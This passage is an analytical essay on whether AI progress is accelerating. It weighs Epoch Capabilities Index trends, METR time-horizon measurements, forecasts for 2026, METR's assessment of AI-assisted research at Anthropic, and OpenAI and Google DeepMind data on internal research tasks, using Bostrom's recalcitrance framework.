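The rate of growth has been steady since then. In Epoch AI's table, the leading score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 155.1 in December and 162.5 in June 2026. It gained about 7.5 points in each half-year, a rate of 15 points a year. A superexponential curve should have produced a larger gain in the second half-year, although a mild acceleration would be hard to see over a single year.

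Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The rule comes from the models METR has measured, so its agreement with METR's recent trend is weaker confirmation than it appears. The estimate still suggests that horizons kept growing fast through mid-2026, when METR's own measurements had become unreliable.

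OpenAI has published a rate of 16.4 points a year for its frontier models since August 2025, measured on its internal version of the index, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. By the same rule, these rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. The gap could reflect a modest acceleration or just the different periods and versions of the index.

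The ECI data therefore fit a single change in 2024 better than continuous acceleration, at least for models released by June 2026. But the data rule out very few predictions about future progress. As Lewis argued, the speed-up in both measures could come from the same change in the tests, and unequal intervals on the ECI scale could also hide an acceleration.

### Forecasts for 2026

These explanations led to different forecasts. Some forecasters expected growth to slow during 2026 and return to a doubling every seven months by the end of the year or in 2027, mainly because they expected reinforcement learning to take a large share of training compute by then. Some had argued as early as mid-2025 that the newest models used nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

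*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that failed within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little because growth might have sped up.

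In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally because its confidence interval was wide. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March she raised her forecast for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

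By November, recent models could reportedly complete tasks about a working week long. To compare this with the trends, we can extrapolate from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026.

| Assumed doubling time | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 14 hours |
| 131 days | 24 hours |
| 3.6 months | 32 hours |
| 89 days | 48 hours |
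| Reported for recent models | about 40 hours |

The reported horizon is nearly three times as long as expected from the long-run trend. It corresponds to a doubling every 97 days, so the expected slowdown had not begun by September. Cotra's January median forecast was too low, and for her revised forecast to be correct, the horizon would have to more than double again by the end of the year.

This comparison is less precise than it looks in the table. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and at the top of that range the doubling time would be about 165 days. If METR also overestimated the length of its longest tasks, growth might have been slower still. A modest slowdown in 2026 is therefore possible, but a full return to the old trend looks unlikely.

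The comparison also does not refute the idea of a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning may have taken longer to catch up than forecasters expected, or AI assistance may have arrived in time to replace it as a source of growth. The forecasters who allowed for a gradual slowdown expected growth to return fully to the old rate in 2027. Results from that year will be more informative, especially if compute growth has not changed by then.

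The measured horizon could also grow very fast for a reason mostly unrelated to compute or better models. Cotra points out that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people cannot usefully share the debugging of one failed test, but a month-long software project often consists of parts that different people can work on at the same time. If most year-long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any length.

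Cotra thinks splitting a long project into smaller parts probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough could take two months. But it might work for many software projects, because AI agents can keep far more detailed records than people would bother with. If it does, the compute needed per additional hour of horizon would fall steeply once models could do the individual parts. She mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would count less of the resulting gain in horizon as progress.

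### Other kinds of work

Horizons have grown at very different rates on tasks unlike METR's own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, chosen because they had both some estimate of human working time and published scores for many leading AI systems. METR ran almost no new experiments.

For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR used the method that Whitfill and colleagues later applied to Llama and Qwen, assuming the average steepness from its own tasks (β of about 0.6). When it had separate results for easy and hard questions, it estimated both the steepness and the horizon. It excluded benchmarks on which human time barely predicted success.

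Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. On a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, they doubled about every three months. Horizons for using a computer's graphical interface were growing at a similar rate but were far shorter, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months. None of the trends was clearly slower than exponential.

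The next table uses fivefold yearly growth in compute for every type of work.

| Type of work | Doubling time | Yearly growth of the horizon | Yearly change in compute per additional unit of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (mock AIME) | about 3 months | 16-fold | falls to 0.3 of its value |
| METR's software tasks since 2024 | about 4 months | 8-fold | falls to 0.6 of its value |
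| Slowest of the software and reasoning benchmarks | about 6 months | 4-fold | rises 1.25-fold |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | about 20 months | 1.5-fold | rises 3.3-fold |

The same general-purpose models often perform all the tasks in the first three rows, so the compute is the same. One larger training run can therefore show falling recalcitrance in mathematics and rising recalcitrance on another benchmark. Tesla, however, trains its own self-driving models. The recalcitrance in the last row assumes that Tesla's compute grew fivefold a year, but it may have grown more slowly.

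The human times behind these estimates are also less reliable than those for METR's own tasks. METR did not time anyone on the mock AIME. Thomas Kwa, who had taken the exam, estimated how the 180 minutes should be divided among the 15 questions, assuming that the longest would take five times as long as the shortest. METR then lengthened the times for questions that people often get wrong. It assumed that a strong student would solve the first question 98% of the time and the last 10%.

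If METR made this correction by dividing each task time by the success rate, as it did for one of the other benchmarks, the range from shortest to longest grows from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold, which is about 2.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Models would appear to go through 2.4 times as many doublings in the same period. Without the correction, the doubling time might have been about seven months instead of three, and recalcitrance would have been rising.

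The difference between mathematics and software in the table could therefore come from how METR assigned times to the questions. The correction may still be right, because a question that only one student in ten can answer is harder than its few minutes suggest. The gap between either field and self-driving is much larger and probably real.

Time horizons are not meaningful for some kinds of work. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. The decline is slow because a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than a question about a short one, so compute per additional hour of time horizon would be meaningless here.

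The nine benchmarks also leave out most jobs. METR notes that they hardly test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It also suspects that researchers tend to create benchmarks for work they expect AI to get better at soon. If so, even the slower trends may be faster than those for typical work, and the compute needed to improve AI at typical work may be rising quickly without anyone having measured it.

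## What AI companies' internal records show

Public benchmarks show how fast models improve, but not how much effort developers put into improving them. AI companies have records of that effort, including computing budgets, staff numbers and how much their researchers use AI. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine many of its records. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published data on how often their models succeed at real research work.

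### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and of the efficiency of methods, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also withheld a few items and could redact any non-public information before publication.

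The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence, and judges overall that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

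The estimate depends on the method and the choice of models. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders cannot test these models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October.

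METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If we apply that share to the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and AI became the main cause later. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this point and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

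### Lower recalcitrance or more effort

In Bostrom's equation, the rate of improvement can double because recalcitrance halves or because optimization power doubles. Someone who measures effort by training compute alone would conclude that recalcitrance had fallen a lot. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% horizon, gives a rough idea of how much. On METR's chart, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026), a LessWrong commenter who redrew the chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

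At 15 points a year, the 80% horizon doubles about every four months, and at 29 points, about every two. If Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, the training compute needed for one more hour of horizon used to fall each year to about 0.6 of the previous year's value and now falls to less than 0.1. The conversion is rough because AECI and ECI are different indexes. METR's public time horizons are also doubling about every 3.6 months rather than every two, although Kinniment and colleagues evaluated only public models, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be ahead of that trend.

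METR's evidence suggests more effort instead. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. It found that AI labour could plausibly be that input. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and does not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

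The speed-up in labour would have to be much larger than the speed-up in progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if training compute and better methods each used to contribute half of progress, and compute is growing no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. She puts the required speed-up at 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

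Better methods in turn require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which we can write as

$$\text{pace of better methods} \propto \sqrt{L \times E},$$

where L is research labour and E is experimental compute. With the same experimental compute, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for the labour speed-up is therefore 4 to 9. The next table applies the same reasoning to several values, assuming that methods used to contribute half of all progress.

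| Research labour (without AI = 1) | Pace of better methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Even these numbers don't account for the fact that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the required speed-up may now be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

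If Cotra is right, recalcitrance has not fallen, because progress has doubled while labour has grown tenfold. Each unit of progress would then take about five times as much labour as it would have without AI. But she inferred the growth in labour from the speed of progress rather than measuring it, and she assumed that ideas become harder to find. Her calculation therefore shows that METR's result is compatible with rising recalcitrance, but does not establish that recalcitrance rose.

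Direct measurements of the labour are weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR gave these estimates little weight because staff had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He finds that, under standard economic assumptions and if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have at least doubled a researcher's output.

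Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and only an AI had checked his mathematics. His result is also a lower bound. In Cotra's model, an increase of only twofold would raise the overall pace by about 20%, far less than METR's estimate. The code figures therefore support the claim that AI contributes to the acceleration, but not that it accounts for most of it.

### Compute that runs the AI researchers

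The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, objects to METR's conclusion because AI labour also requires compute. Anthropic uses inference compute for software engineering, experiment design, analysis and producing training data, and every leading developer has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. METR's confident statement covers only training compute.

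Whitfill and colleagues left inference out of their compute totals, which was reasonable when people did nearly all the research. But if a company now spends heavily on AI agents that do research, the compute those agents use is part of the research effort. A measure that included it would show recalcitrance falling more slowly than a measure based on training compute alone, or perhaps not falling.

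Anthropic has not published how fast this spending has grown, but OpenAI's figures give some idea. According to dprkay's reading of one OpenAI chart, the top tenth of its researchers by spending each used at least $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI only a tenth of the listed price, dprkay expects that it could afford only a few more doublings of this spending. AI labour can still grow after that if better models get more research done per dollar, but it could not grow as quickly through spending alone.

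Economists have a broader version of this objection. Imas and Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, which, as Naam notes, leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Anthropic had the money to increase its spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute.

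METR can reply that it ruled out one of the largest inputs. That leaves staff, data, experiments and the cost of running AI agents. This last input overlaps with METR's own explanation, because a company that buys AI labour is increasing its spending. Hiring may also have mattered. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, including one who called it the biggest factor.

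Imas and Garicano's result casts doubt on the 80% share credited to AI, but not much on the view that effort increased. If inputs grew fast enough to explain the faster progress, each unit of input produced about as much progress as before, and recalcitrance stayed roughly constant.

### A slow starting point

The strongest argument for a fall in recalcitrance comes from a critic of METR's conclusion. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up in ECI came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their trend also became about twice as steep.

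Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may have the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted about a year later. In that case, the new method would have made Anthropic's models easier to improve for a while, lowering recalcitrance without AI systems doing the research.

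METR accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. The estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, suggests that some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up. METR's timeline is also consistent with nostalgebraist's explanation for late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept progress fast since then, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

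The shape of the trend might help distinguish a single improvement, which could produce a jump followed by a return to the old slope, from growing help from AI, which should make the slope steeper. The AI blogger Zvi argues that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased models rule this out because progress stayed fast afterwards. He thinks METR's report shows an acceleration that had been obvious for some time.

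However, a jump at Mythos combined with a change of slope fits the data about as well. When dprkay fitted both, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to give researchers time to use it, gave 1.69. These fits rely on few models, and dprkay had an AI produce the charts, so the exact values mean little. The fits do suggest that the 1.9 figure may combine a one-time gain with a smaller lasting acceleration. nostalgebraist's explanation differs, however, because OpenAI's faster rate persisted after its break, and a steeper slope at Anthropic would fit that pattern too.

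### What Anthropic redacted

The public version of the assessment omits most of the evidence that could settle these questions. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the missing material includes estimates of the acceleration in training, forecasts for future models, the analysis of several bottlenecks, and a breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. We would need that breakdown to separate recalcitrance from effort. The public version also redacts one researcher's preferred explanation, identifying it only as a factor other than AI.

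Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that it was hard to say exactly how much.

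METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal, but there are some reasons to give that judgement weight. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although the companies provide access and tokens. The team had expected less acceleration before seeing the data, and most members changed their minds. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private records and found that the report understated the acceleration.

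Even so, both METR and Anthropic's researchers found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Based on the assessment, Anthropic's progress on benchmarks likely sped up, and it is fairly likely that more effort was a large part of the reason. The 80% figure looks much less certain than either conclusion.

METR also found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. If this held up, it would be important evidence about future recalcitrance. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

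AECI is also limited to tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that this could exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and that developers may have fitted their models too closely to the benchmarks. But it also notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in practical effects. The data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more directly relevant to this problem.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

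In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly success rates for AI on internal research tasks of different lengths, covering January to July. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but only for one period. In November, OpenAI updated its data with more detail, a revised method and a longer series.

Naam uses these charts to estimate 80% time horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also uses ECI to estimate the time horizons of the companies' models on METR's tasks. Those estimates are nearly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and a little over six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

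The benchmark side of Naam's comparison seems reasonable. Recent models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, and METR originally found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. That implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, close to Naam's figure for OpenAI. But the ratio varies between models. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 0.09 times its 50% horizon, and that ratio would imply an 80% horizon of 3.6 hours for the recent models. The gap at OpenAI would then be about 14-fold instead of 33-fold.

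The figures for real work are uncertain because researchers sometimes give an AI ambiguous or impossible instructions, and the tools it uses sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes to allow for failures from these causes. He writes that the uncertainty in this correction does not change his overall conclusions much.

A correction like this can be large because an 80% success rate leaves little room for failures. If a tenth of tasks at every length are impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. For a model whose true 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, as is typical on METR's curve, the impossible tasks would cut the measured 80% horizon by about 55%, but the 50% horizon by only about 23%. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would have no meaningful 80% horizon.

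The 50% horizon is therefore a better basis for comparison. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. On the same curve, this corresponds to a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, roughly 17 times shorter than the 40 hours reported for METR's tasks. This is a rough conversion of one published figure, so a ratio of 10 or 30 would not be surprising.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the times of skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers in its small experiment. If OpenAI and Google measured length by how long their own researchers would take, we should expect a large gap. METR and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had both acknowledged that real work might differ from the benchmark in this way.

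Naam accepts a difference of up to tenfold but argues that the gaps are larger. Dividing his figures by ten leaves gaps of 3.3-fold at OpenAI and 4.1-fold at Google. At the recent growth rate in METR's data, those gaps equal about six or seven months of progress, compared with about a year and a half for the undivided figures. Naam is probably right that nobody should read METR's chart as the length of real research tasks that AI can handle, but weaker performance may account for a gap much smaller than 33-fold.

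The growth rate matters more for recalcitrance than the gap does. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter but doubled just as often, each additional hour would require more compute, but that requirement would change in the same way from year to year. Naam claims they double less often. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

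At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon should have grown about 2.2-fold over those four months. If OpenAI's R&D compute still grows 3.5-fold a year, the horizon would have to grow 52% over the same period to keep recalcitrance constant. Slower growth would mean that recalcitrance was rising on real research tasks while falling on the benchmark. But four months is a short test, and a small change in the share of faulty tasks could easily push the growth of a horizon measured at 80% success above or below 52%.

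The tasks may also have changed. METR gives every model the same suite, whereas researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. As models improve, researchers may trust them with vaguer and harder work of the same length, which would hide part of the improvement. Researchers may also learn to avoid tasks that AI does badly, which would exaggerate the improvement. Google's data can't help resolve this because they cover only one period and so show no trend.

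AI could speed up research a lot even if its time horizons on real work are short. A researcher who can hand over many small tasks, check the results and correct the failures may work much faster even if AI can rarely finish a day's work alone. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI assistance. When researchers work this way, they still decide what to work on and supply much of the effort, so AI labour can raise optimization power only as far as they can direct it.
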